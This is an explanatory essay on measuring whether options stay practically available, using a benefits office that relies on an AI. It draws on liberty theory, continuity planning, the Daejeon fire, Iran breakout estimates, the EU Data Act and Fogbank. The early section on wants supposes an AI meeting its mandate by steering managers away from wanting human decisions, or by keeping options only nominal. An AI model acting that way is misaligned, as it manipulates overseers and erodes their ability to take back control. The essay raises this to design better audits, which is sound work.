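# Measuring whether an option is practically available: time, cost, know-how and friction

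## What makes an option practically available

An option is practically available when a stated person or body could use it successfully within stated limits of time, money, know-how and friction. It is nominally available when it exists in law, contract, software or records, however hard it is to use. For example, a right of appeal is nominally available to everyone the statute covers, but practically available only to those who can find the form, meet the deadline and pay the lawyer.

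The difference between nominal and practical availability matters for artificial intelligence because people who hand a task to an AI often want to be able to take it back. They can give the AI an option-preservation mandate, which is an instruction or objective that requires it to keep stated choices open to people. Suppose the rule that permits a return to human work stays in force for ten years, while the people who could do the work retire and nobody trains new ones. The AI has kept to its mandate in the nominal sense, but the option stopped being practically available at some point in those years that no one can identify.

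An option's exercise cost is everything it takes to use the option: time, money, know-how and friction. The exerciser is the person or body that would use it. Know-how is the skill and knowledge, written or unwritten, that the exerciser needs. Friction is the paperwork, discouragement, social pressure and need for other people's cooperation that make it harder for the exerciser to succeed after deciding to use the option.

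Some British rail services are formally available but of little practical use. A "parliamentary train" is a service that an operator runs only to avoid the costly procedure for closing a line. Railway World's *Parliamentary train to Stockport* (2022) describes one between Stalybridge and Stockport, near Manchester. For many years it was a single journey from Stockport on Fridays. By 2022 it was a round trip from Stalybridge on Saturday mornings, with half an hour in Stockport before the train went back. That allows a short Saturday visit but not a commute to a weekday job. The operator keeps the service because running one train a week is cheaper than closing the line. An AI required only to keep an option nominally available could make a similar calculation and keep the option in a form that few people can use.

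The example used from here on is invented, including its numbers. A benefits office uses an AI to decide 10,000 claims a week and has instructed it to keep open the option of returning to decisions by human caseworkers.

### Why wants are the wrong thing to measure

Checking such a mandate by asking people whether they have the options they want can miss obstacles. Each year, the office's managers could fill in a survey on whether they would like to return to human decisions and, if so, what is stopping them. In a year when none of them wanted to return, the result would look perfect even if there were obstacles, because nobody would report any.

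An AI could get that result in two ways. It could keep it easy to return to human caseworkers, or it could lead people to stop thinking of returning. The second may well take less work, and the AI wouldn't need to lie. Weekly reports that dwell on human caseworkers' error rates would be enough, and a few years of smooth running might be too. Designers who train or reward an AI on this kind of test reward both methods equally.

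Philosophers met the same problem in defining freedom. *Positive and Negative Liberty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual solution, due to Hillel Steiner and others, which is that a person is free if nothing prevents her from doing whatever she *might* desire to do. If only her actual desires counted, she could become freer by wanting less, and, in the entry's example, a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, compared giving up frustrated desires to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. A test for an option-preservation mandate should follow Steiner's definition and measure what the managers could do if they came to want it.

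People's wants sometimes change for good reasons, so the case against listening to them is not decisive. If the AI decides claims better than the caseworkers did, a manager may have lost interest in going back because of the evidence. John Christman, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, would have us ask whether a desire came from reflection on the alternatives or from pressure, manipulation or ignorance. An auditor could in principle ask this about every manager, but it looks very hard to answer, especially when the AI under audit wrote most of what the managers have read on the subject. The main advantage of measuring what managers could do is that the result doesn't depend on how they formed their opinions. Their present wishes are still useful for deciding which options belong in the mandate and when to remove one openly.

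Counting how often people use an option is no better a measure of its availability than asking whether they want it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions keep control over the AI they adopt, Tran (2026) distinguishes having a capacity from using it. An institution can have a sound way of correcting course for years without needing it. When an institution changes supplier, the cause may be a price shock or a budget cut, so the change alone is poor evidence that the institution can correct its mistakes.

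### Whether a cost takes an option away

Philosophers disagree about whether a high cost removes an option or leaves it in place at a high price.

In his 1958 lecture, Berlin considered a man too poor to afford something that no law forbids, such as a loaf of bread or a lawsuit. He thought it very plausible to call the man as unfree to have it as if the law banned it. But he held that mere incapacity is not a lack of political freedom, so the man has a complaint about freedom only if other people's arrangements keep him poor. Berlin also held that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how hard each possibility is to realise, which makes freedom a matter of degree. The economist Amartya Sen moved further from defining freedom by what the law permits. He distinguished formal freedom, the absence of a ban, from capability, what a person is really able to do or be. If the law lets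 the benefits office return to human decisions but the office has only thirty caseworkers left, it has the formal freedom to do so but lacks the capability.

Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer distinguish putting a price on something from preventing people from getting it, since anyone who pays the price gets it. But the price does rule out the combination of having the thing and keeping the money. Carter and Kramer argue that the extent of a person's freedom depends on how many such combinations other people prevent, and not just on how many single actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who can reach their goals only by bowing and scraping to a master. They are less free than people who can reach the same goals unconditionally, because they cannot reach them without bowing. The argument extends easily to people who can get something only by paying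 for it.

A toy calculation shows how much we can measure with the second view. Suppose a school has 10 units of money, three projects that cost 3 units each, and an option that costs *c*, such as replacing its software supplier. We can then count the sets of projects, including the empty set, that the school could still afford alongside the option.

| Cost of the option (*c*) | Money left | Affordable sets of other projects |
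|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | none: the school cannot pay | 0 |

Up to a cost of 10 the school remains free to change supplier, on the view that Carter and Kramer defend, and yet most of what it could have done along with the change has gone. At 11 no combination containing the option is left, so the option itself is gone too, and here the two camps agree. (A bare count treats every project as equally worth having, so it would make a crude score to build into an AI's objective.)

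So a mandate's drafters do not need to settle the philosophy, because somebody should record the exercise cost either way. A rising exercise cost shrinks the option itself if Berlin or Sen is right, and shrinks what the exerciser can have together with the option if Carter and Kramer are right. The second view also helps in deciding what to record. If the benefits office could return to human decisions only by taking all the staff from its fraud team and telephone lines, the auditor should record the loss of those services as well as the salaries.

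The two traditions differ over which causes matter. Many writers on negative liberty, or freedom as the absence of obstacles, count only obstacles that other people create. On this view, a locked door makes you unfree to leave the house, while a snowdrift merely makes you unable to. Friedrich Hayek counted only what people impose intentionally, whereas Berlin included the part other people play in frustrating someone's wishes "with or without the intention of doing so". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sen among those who take a much wider view of what counts as a constraint.

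Hayek's rule would work badly for a mandate, because an office can lose the ability to return to its old system without anyone intending it. Caseworkers retire, manuals go out of date and budgets shift to whatever is in use. An auditor who counted only deliberate obstacles would find none and report that the option was intact. It seems better to measure how hard the option is to use, whatever the cause, and then ask how much of any added difficulty the AI caused. The AI's share matters for deciding whether it broke its mandate, but the office's ability to get its claims decided depends on the total difficulty.

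### What survives a commitment

A mandate of this kind protects what Tran calls retained option value, which is the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed resources to a technology. The institution might modify the system, move to another provider, return to a lower-technology process, or end the application while continuing the underlying service. Whether any of these is feasible depends on usable data exports, the expertise the institution has kept, and the cost of the move. Leaving a cloud provider, for instance, may require staff to rewrite applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace identity and monitoring services, and learn new tools. A state can have full legal jurisdiction over a service and still be unable to make such a move without disrupting it.

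In one hypothetical hospital, an oversight committee has the power to order a system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. In a second, switching systems would be technically straightforward, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint about the current one. Tran describes the first hospital as constrained by implementation and the second by authorization. An auditor would miss the first hospital's problem by looking only at the committee's powers, and the second's by looking only at staffing and equipment.

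Tran also ranks a tested export or migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as better evidence that an institution could leave than a list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate. The ranking rests on argument; Tran treats option value as a qualitative concept and finds that the published national indicators in the review leave feasible exit largely unmeasured. The argument is still a good one, because a termination clause establishes only that the supplier may not stop the customer from leaving, while a trial migration exposes obstacles that nobody thought to list, such as an export file that will not open or a password that only one engineer knew. Trial results do become outdated, since a migration that worked three years ago involved a smaller system and different staff.

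Lead times create the same problem for governments. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that states should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They stress that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years. A government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late, even if its legislature had the authority all along. One can accept this point about preparation while doubting their wider case, which rests on a real chance of transformative AI within ten years.

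Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit to keep options available, because they think the stakes are comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Tran is more cautious, because keeping staff, testing migrations and maintaining fallbacks may all reduce efficiency in the short term, and no institution can remove every dependency. The cautious view seems right for a benefits office. Measuring exercise cost shows what it would take to go back, but the office still has to decide how much that possibility is worth.

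### What to write down before measuring

The question "Could the office go back to human decisions?" can't be answered until its terms are specified. Gerald MacCallum, a legal philosopher, argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom has three parts: who is free, from what constraints, and to do or become what. Tran similarly treats alternatives as feasible only relative to a specified decision, acceptable service requirements, available resources and a time horizon. For an option-preservation mandate, this comes to five terms, which the drafters should specify before anyone collects data. Otherwise whoever does the measuring, possibly the AI itself, can choose terms that favor a particular result.

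1. The exerciser. Here it is the benefits office, acting through its own management. A ministry that could borrow caseworkers from other offices would be a different exerciser with a lower exercise cost. The entry should also name the person who has the authority to make the decision, or the office may turn out to be Tran's second hospital.
2. The result wanted. Human caseworkers decide the claims. The drafters need to say whether a caseworker who approves the AI's recommendation with one click has decided anything. In this example that does not count.
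3. The service floor, which is the lowest level of performance at which using the option counts as success. The office sets it at 8,000 decisions a week.
4. The resources allowed. These cover staff, money and outside help, and the entry must say whether the AI may assist with the handover. Whether know-how that only the AI holds counts as the office's own is a harder question, but leaving it blank would amount to answering yes.
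5. The time allowed. The clock starts when the office decides to return and stops when it reaches the service floor. The interval is the time to restore.

For the fourth and fifth entries, the office would have to set numerical limits on exercise cost, beyond which the option no longer counts as practically available. The staffing requirement follows from the third entry alone. A caseworker decides 50 claims a week, so reaching the floor of 8,000 takes 8,000 ÷ 50 = 160 caseworkers. The office starts with 200, which is 40 more than the floor requires and enough to decide 10,000 claims a week, the AI's entire load.

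If 10,000 claims keep arriving each week and the caseworkers decide only the floor of 8,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 a week and reaches 20,000 after ten weeks. An office that expected to work without the AI for a year would want either a higher floor or a limit on how long it may run at this one. A floor of 10,000 would require all 200 caseworkers, leaving no margin from the first day.

Even with a floor of 8,000 claims a week, the office has less margin than it appears to. If 41 of its 200 caseworkers leave, the remaining 159 can decide only 7,950 claims a week at 50 each. The office could also miss the floor with a full staff if the caseworkers have not decided a claim for some time and work more slowly. At 40 claims a week each, all 200 are needed to reach 8,000, and at 39 they fall 200 claims short.

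## Measuring the time and money needed to restore an option

The benefits office has a service floor of 8,000 decisions a week, but it has not yet decided how long it may take to reach that floor or how much it may spend. Business continuity planning, which prepares organisations to keep running through disruptions such as fires and cyberattacks, has standard ways of setting both limits.

### Working back from the delay people can bear

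Continuity planners start with how long people can go without the service. In the international standard ISO 22301, the maximum tolerable period of disruption is the time it would take for the harm to become unacceptable. Mid Sussex District Council's *Business continuity policy appendix A* gives this definition and also defines the minimum acceptable level of service during a disruption, which is close to a service floor. The recovery time objective is the time limit for resuming the service after an incident. BCMpedia's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)* gives the wording of the 2012 standard, which requires this limit to be shorter than the maximum tolerable period.

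Part of the reason is the backlog. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) points out that staff need time to process missed work after a system comes back, and that this time must also fit within the tolerable period. If the AI stopped and nobody decided a claim for six weeks, 60,000 claims would be waiting. At full strength the caseworkers can only keep pace with new claims, so the backlog would never shrink without overtime. The office should therefore estimate both when it will reach the floor and when it will clear the backlog.

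A recovery time objective is measured from the incident, which works well for a fire because people notice it right away. An office that relies on an AI may need to go back to working without it because of a problem that nobody sees at first, such as the AI wrongly refusing one kind of claim. The time to restore starts only after someone notices the problem and the managers decide to go back.

Let *T* be the delay that claimants can tolerate, counted from the moment the need arises. Let *N* be the time to notice the need, *D* the time to decide, and *R* the time to restore. If each stage starts when the previous one ends, claimants wait *N* + *D* + *R* in all. The wait stays within *T* only if

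*R* ≤ *T* − *N* − *D*.

The office's managers judge that claimants can go at most 42 days without a reliable service. They expect to notice a serious fault within 5 days and decide how to respond within another 7. That leaves 42 − 5 − 7 = 30 days, which the office uses as its limit on the time to restore.

Each extra day spent noticing or deciding leaves one less day for restoring. If a fault went unnoticed for 20 days, the office would have 42 − 20 − 7 = 15 days left, half of what it planned for. An auditor who starts timing when the director gives the order will miss this, so the audit should also check the 5 days allowed for noticing and the 7 for deciding, for example by asking how long the office took to notice its last three serious faults and who noticed them. The rule is a little too strict because the stages can overlap. The office could gain several days by starting refresher training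 while the managers were still deciding, though some of that training would be wasted if they decided to stay with the AI.

### What the money pays for

The money falls into three parts: the one-off changeover, the output lost during it, and the yearly cost of keeping the option ready.

The office expects its changeover to cost $2.0m, with $0.8m for retraining caseworkers and $1.2m for the systems they would use. Overtime to make up some of the decisions lost during the changeover adds $0.6m, bringing the total to $2.6m. The office's spending limit is the $3m reserve it holds for this purpose, so it has $0.4m to spare.

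The office pays for only part of the lost output, through overtime. A claimant whose payment comes six weeks late may borrow at a high rate or fall behind on the rent, and neither appears in the office's accounts. The simplest way to record these delays is to count the late claims and how many days late each one is. Converting those days into dollars would require a judgement about how to combine time and money, which the office can leave until it sets its thresholds.

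The time needed also depends on who can release the reserve. Swanson and colleagues would give a senior official, such as the chief information officer, the final authority to activate a recovery plan and decide how much to spend on it. If the director of the benefits office can order a return to human decisions but needs the ministry's permission to spend the $3m, the 30-day estimate is too optimistic unless it includes the weeks spent waiting for permission.

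The yearly cost of readiness, which includes refresher courses, software licences and drills, is separate from the $2.6m and comes out of the ordinary budget rather than the reserve. An organisation can usually spend more each year to recover faster. For computer systems, Swanson and colleagues describe a range of standby sites. A cold site has space and electricity but no equipment, so it is cheap to keep but slow to start. A hot site costs more because it has equipment and support staff in place. A benefits office with a cold arrangement might have empty desks and a manual. In a hot arrangement, some caseworkers would decide real claims every week.

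Swanson and colleagues suggest choosing between such arrangements by balancing the cost of a longer disruption against the cost of a faster recovery. This is sensible as long as the cost of disruption includes everybody's losses. An office that counted only its own losses would choose a slower and cheaper arrangement than its claimants would want.

Spending on readiness is also easy to cut, because the consequences, such as the loss of trained staff, appear only when somebody tries to use the option. A report that gives the $2.6m should therefore also give the yearly spending that figure depends on. If the office halved its refresher training and still quoted last year's $0.8m for retraining, an auditor should ask for the basis for that figure.

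### Planning for a slow restoration

An average can hide a serious risk of missing the limit. Suppose that ten trial restorations took 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 37 and 51 days. The mean is 26 days, which is within the 30-day limit, but two of the ten restorations missed the limit, one by three weeks. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine restorations in ten finish, is 37 days.

Both the mean and the 90th percentile are worth reporting. The mean is the right number for estimating total spending over many restorations. The 90th percentile is better for deciding whether the option is practically available, because the office may need it only once, and a fast trial doesn't help claimants who wait 51 days in the real event. The slow cases may also matter most, because an office is more likely to abandon its AI when the supplier has collapsed or an attack has damaged its records,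 which is also when changeovers are slow.

Ten trials are too few to estimate a 90th percentile precisely, and most offices won't run even ten. They will have to build the estimate from drills on separate stages, such as retraining and opening the old records. Mean times for consecutive stages can be added, but 90th percentiles generally can't. If the stages are independent, they are unlikely to all go badly at once, so adding their 90th percentiles usually overestimates the 90th percentile for the whole process. The sum may be about right if one cause, such as a cyberattack, slows every stage.

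The same applies to money. If $2.6m is the average estimate, the office still doesn't know whether it could pay for a changeover that goes badly. An overrun of 16 per cent would take the cost past its $3m reserve, and overruns of that size are not rare in computer projects.

### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It destroyed 96 computer systems, and the government suspended 647 in all. Two days later, officials expected full restoration to take about two weeks, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*, a news agency report. By 30 September they expected it to take at least four weeks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* puts the actual time at 95 days, nearly seven times the first estimate.

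The number of affected systems also rose to 709 during the recovery. The table combines figures from two Sakshi Post articles, *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea* and *33.6 pc of online govt services restored after data centre fire*, and from *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*, an article in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo about the end of the recovery.

| Date | Days after the fire | All systems back | Essential systems back |
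|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 4 | 91 of 647 (14%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| 11 October | 15 | 238 of 709 (34%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 14 November | 49 | at least 652 of 709 (92%) | not given |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | all |

The time to restore depends heavily on the service floor. Restoration takes four days or less if the floor is half the essential systems, but 95 days if it is all of them. Both figures are correct, but a government that announced only one would give people who depended on a particular service a poor idea of how long they would wait.

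A count of restored systems also doesn't measure how much data was recovered. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The exception was the G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' work files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that the drive had 125,000 users and allegedly wasn't backed up because of its size. The government could announce at the end of December that it had restored every system, even though those files were gone. Recovery wasn't quick even for the 95 systems with backups, because officials still had to find a new site for them in another city.

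In the meantime, other people did extra work that a recovery time doesn't measure. People had to visit a local office to file a complaint with the government, and bereaved families had to contact crematoriums one by one because the national booking site was down, Sakshi Post reported. It also reported that a week after the fire, the interior minister was still in talks with the presidential office and the financial authorities about reserve funds for the restoration. The benefits office would be in the same position if it had a recovery plan but no authority to spend the $3m.

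In October 2026 the South Korean government set a target of one hour for restoring its 76 most important systems. It plans to run each of them at two data centres at once, which is close to the most expensive arrangement that Swanson and colleagues describe. Only a drill or another disaster can show whether the government can meet the target.

### Iran's breakout time

Diplomats have used a similar measure, called breakout time, for Iran's option of building a nuclear weapon, which they wanted to keep slow. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) explains that for Iran, "enough" usually meant 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months in 2013, before an interim deal.

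The American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement had guidance to extend breakout time to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They did this by limiting Iran to running 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and keeping 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The 12-month figure does not appear in the agreement. Defense One notes that the negotiators could keep breakout time steady while trading one limit against another, for example by allowing more uranium and fewer centrifuges.

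The year was supposed to give other governments time to notice, decide and act. This reasoning resembles the benefits office's subtraction, except that the office wants its own restoration to finish before a deadline, while the governments wanted Iran's breakout to take longer than their response. By this reasoning, Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* put the danger point at around one month, because the agreement's dispute procedure took 30 days.

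Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued that breakout times of 6, 12 and 24 months were practically equivalent, since the United States could launch air strikes within days. Sceptics replied that the evidence of a breakout would probably be ambiguous and that Western governments would be slow to confront Iran. Much of this disagreement was about how quickly other governments could notice a breakout and decide how to respond, so a more precise estimate of breakout time would not have settled it.

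The figure left out most of the steps between the material and a usable weapon. Iran would still have had to turn uranium gas into a metal core, assemble explosives around it and fit the warhead to a missile, which Crisis Group thought would take another 6 to 18 months. A country that wanted to test one bomb and keep another would need twice the material. The estimate was also based on Iran using sites that inspectors were watching, whereas American intelligence agencies thought a secret site was more likely. And it measured only what Iran could do. By 2015, Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, and Iran had not built a bomb.

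Experts disagreed even about the part that the figure did count. They made different assumptions about how well the centrifuges worked, how many would break, how quickly Iran could rearrange them and how much uranium it would waste. In June 2020 their estimates ranged from three to six months, although they all used the same inspectors' report. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended the one-year estimate against a critic largely by defending its assumption about average centrifuge output. If each machine produces half as much, the same enrichment takes about twice as long.

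The confusion between material and weapon has continued since the United States left the agreement in 2018. In August 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, bb.lv's *Иран сохранил запасы урана для 10 ядерных бомб* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that Iran still seemed to have enough uranium for nine or ten bombs "in a few weeks". It also quoted the physicist James Acton, who thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year if nobody interfered. Presumably the first figure covers only the enrichment and the second covers the whole weapon. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it measured the time until the caseworkers' screens came on, rather than the time until the caseworkers reached 8,000 decisions a week.

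The attacks have also made the inputs harder to check. Último Segundo's *Programa nuclear do Irã entra em fase de máxima incerteza* (2026) describes doubts about the stockpile and reduced capacity for inspection. An estimate based on uranium and machines can also miss the knowledge of the people who use them. CNA's *With its new leverage over the Strait of Hormuz* describes that knowledge as perhaps more important than the equipment and much harder to destroy. The benefits office faces the opposite risk, because it could keep all its equipment but lose the people who know how to use it.

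### Leaving a cloud provider in the European Union

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, limits the time and cost of leaving a cloud service. Customers can move to another provider or bring their data and software in-house, and the provider may demand at most two months' notice. After that, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the move must take no more than 30 calendar days, during which the provider must help and the contract stays in force.

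If a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, the provider can extend it to as much as seven months, but must give its reasons within 14 working days of the request, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*. A customer who has to give full notice can therefore expect to be out in about three months, or nine at worst.

Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to impose only reduced switching charges, and from 12 January 2027 they generally won't be allowed to impose any. These rules still stood in November 2026. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position on amending them, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations won't start until the European Parliament has its own position. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes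 Amendments to Data Act*, the proposals would exempt some contracts made on or before 12 September 2025 from the switching duties, mainly those for heavily adapted services and those with smaller providers. The limits on charges would still apply to these contracts.

If the benefits office were in the EU and its AI ran on such a service, three months would exceed the 30-day limit, but whether that matters depends on why the office is leaving. Claimants lose nothing during the notice period if the office wants a cheaper supplier and the AI is still deciding claims properly. But if the office is leaving because the AI refuses valid claims, keeping the contract in force does not help claimants, and the office needs its caseworkers working within 30 days whether or not the move is complete.

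The legal deadline also covers less than the office's own deadline. It applies to the transfer of data and software, but staff may still have to rebuild applications and learn new tools afterward, as Tran's account of cloud migration suggests. Providers can withhold data about the internal functioning of their service to protect trade secrets, as long as this does not delay the switch. An office might therefore receive every claim file and still not know how the AI had weighed them. The Act also has an exception for fully bespoke services, so a system built for one office might fall outside many of these rules.

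The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that even when the switching charge is zero, a provider can impose a penalty for ending a contract early if it gave the customer the relevant information beforehand. The Council's text would state explicitly that providers may charge such penalties in fixed-term contracts. A penalty of $0.5m would raise the benefits office's bill from $2.6m to $3.1m, which is more than its reserve.

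## Measuring the know-how an option requires

The benefits office can meet its 30-day limit only if enough of its staff still know how to decide claims, or can relearn it in time. The payroll and training budget don't show whether either is true. Know-how is harder to measure than time or money because some of it was never written down, and the people who have it may not realise they are using it.

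### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and pass on in documents. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Most people who ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach a beginner to ride. An experienced caseworker may likewise doubt a letter from an employer before she can say what is wrong with it.

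MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Later generations could build them again, but would have to repeat much of the original invention process.

The best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of it, with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority. But according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their study, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Part of the delay came from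 having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which had little to do with tacit knowledge. Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but its copy also took longer than the original and ended up with a significantly different design. Having a few people from the American team was evidently not enough, perhaps because each had known only part of the work.

By the 1990s American laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgement, and that no more than a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced. (Designers have some reason to say this about their own jobs.)

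MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. The know-how an option requires therefore depends on the service floor, the minimum standard the option has to meet. If the benefits office only had to pay every claimant the same emergency sum, clerks with a list of names could do it, but deciding 8,000 claims a week on their merits takes people who have learned the job.

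### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s, closed the plant, and found in 2000 that it needed more of it to extend the warheads' lives. The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

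The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had kept few records of how Fogbank was made. Almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old production buildings. NNSA anticipated these problems, listing Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and planning to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material.

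NNSA judged that two years would be enough to relearn the process. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time available. Work at the pilot plant also stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed the next year on a smaller scale than planned. NNSA had also put off the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank and partly because NNSA was confident that, having made Fogbank before, it could make it again. In a review of another warhead programme, NNSA had itself warned against reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again".

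In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the cause, citing an article published by the Los Alamos laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. The warhead needed an impurity that the old process had happened to leave in, and nobody had documented that a later step relied on it.

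Unlike the cyclist, who can ride even if she can't explain how, the original team apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them before they retired might not have revealed it. The benefits office could have a similar gap. Suppose caseworkers used to settle disputes about late claims by looking at the postmark, but the office now scans every letter and throws the envelope away. The manual still requires caseworkers to check the date of posting, but they no longer have the postmark.

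GAO puts the cost overrun at $69m. NNSA spent $22m on fixing production, $23m on the substitute in case that failed, and $24m on keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. So less than a third of the money went on relearning how to make Fogbank. The time it took depends on when the count starts. NNSA missed its schedule by one year, but about eight years passed between the decision to make Fogbank again and a process that NNSA could approve.

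In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe and said that it had faced the normal difficulties of building a new plant, made worse by retirements. The Center read GAO's findings as evidence of bad management, not of missing expertise. Those findings partly support this reading, since the delay in opening the plant matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly. But better management would mainly have given NNSA more time to relearn, and it would have needed less time if the old staff had still been there. NNSA's denial is also hard to reconcile with the impurity, because a recipe is incomplete if following it produces the wrong material.

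### Counting qualified people and retraining the rest

An auditor can measure know-how by counting the people who are qualified now, timing how long it takes to retrain people to provide the minimum acceptable level of service, and recording how often competent newcomers succeed using only the documents.

Job titles don't reliably show how many people are qualified, so the auditor should count a caseworker only if she can already decide 50 claims a week without help and with an acceptable error rate. The auditor should also count each role separately, because extra people in one role don't make up for a shortage in another. If only one person can operate the old payment system, the office depends on that person however many caseworkers it has.

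Retraining time should be counted until the office as a whole reaches its floor, which may be well before everyone has recovered their old speed. Suppose 140 of the 200 caseworkers are still qualified and the other 60 are out of practice. The 140 can decide 7,000 claims a week, so the 60 need to contribute only 1,000, or about 17 each. But the 60 need teachers, and the best ones are among the 140. The table shows the effect of taking ten qualified caseworkers off claims to teach.

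| Week of retraining | Claims decided by each returning caseworker | Office total if nobody has to teach | Office total if ten qualified caseworkers teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7,300 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 12 | 7,720 | 7,220 |
| 3 | 20 | 8,200 | 7,700 |
| 4 | 26 | 8,560 | 8,060 |

With ten people teaching, the office reaches its floor in the fourth week, or by day 28 if retraining starts on the day of the decision. That leaves two days for preparation, such as booking rooms and recovering passwords. An estimate that left out the teachers would have been a week shorter.

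People who once had a skill generally relearn it much faster than beginners learn it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept this but argue that relearning is still too slow for urgent work, where people need the skill before they have had time to recover it. They have no data of their own, but the point follows from the office's deadline. An auditor should also time former caseworkers and new recruits separately, because a retraining time measured on staff who decided claims two years ago would be far too short for an office that had since replaced them.

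### How much a document may leave its reader to work out

A manual always leaves something out, so the office needs a way to judge when it leaves out too much. American patent law has a test for this. An inventor must describe an invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it without what courts call "undue experimentation", though some trial and error is acceptable.

In *In re Wands* (1988), a federal appeals court set out eight factors for deciding when experimentation is undue: the amount of experimentation needed, the guidance in the document, whether it has working examples, the nature of the invention, existing knowledge, the skill of people in the field, how predictable the field is, and how much the inventor claims. The case concerned antibodies for detecting hepatitis B. The inventors had produced 143 promising cell lines, tested nine and found that four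 made antibodies of the kind they claimed. The patent office counted 4 successes in 143, or under 3 per cent. The inventors counted 4 in 9, or 44 per cent, because they had not tested the others. The court sided with the inventors, noting that researchers in the field expected to screen many cell lines to find a good one.

The success rate in a newcomer test also depends on the denominator. If 20 newcomers start, 5 give up and 9 succeed, the rate is 45 per cent of those who started but 60 per cent of those who finished. The first figure is the right one here, since the office would have to replace the people who gave up. With only 20 people, however, that figure is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 68 per cent.

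The US Supreme Court applied the rule more strictly in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had claimed every antibody that worked in a certain way, possibly millions, but had identified only 26. For the rest it offered two general procedures, which the Court considered little more than "two research assignments". By the same reasoning, worked examples of housing claims do not show that a newcomer could decide disability claims. The test cases should include the rare and difficult kinds of claim the office would have to handle.

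For the benefits office, a suitable skilled person would be a caseworker who has decided similar claims elsewhere but has never worked at this office. She may consult the manual and the old case files, and make mistakes and correct them, but she may not ask former staff. Looking up a term or trying two ways of filling in a form counts as ordinary experimentation. The documents have failed, however, if the manual has no rule for couples who separated halfway through the year and she has to invent one.

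The legal test has no numerical limit, and judges apply it to an imaginary reader. The office can recruit real readers and set its own limit, for example that four in five newcomers should reach 50 claims a week within a month. It still has to allow for unusual cases that its trials might not include, such as a missing postmark.

### What using AI does to people's skills

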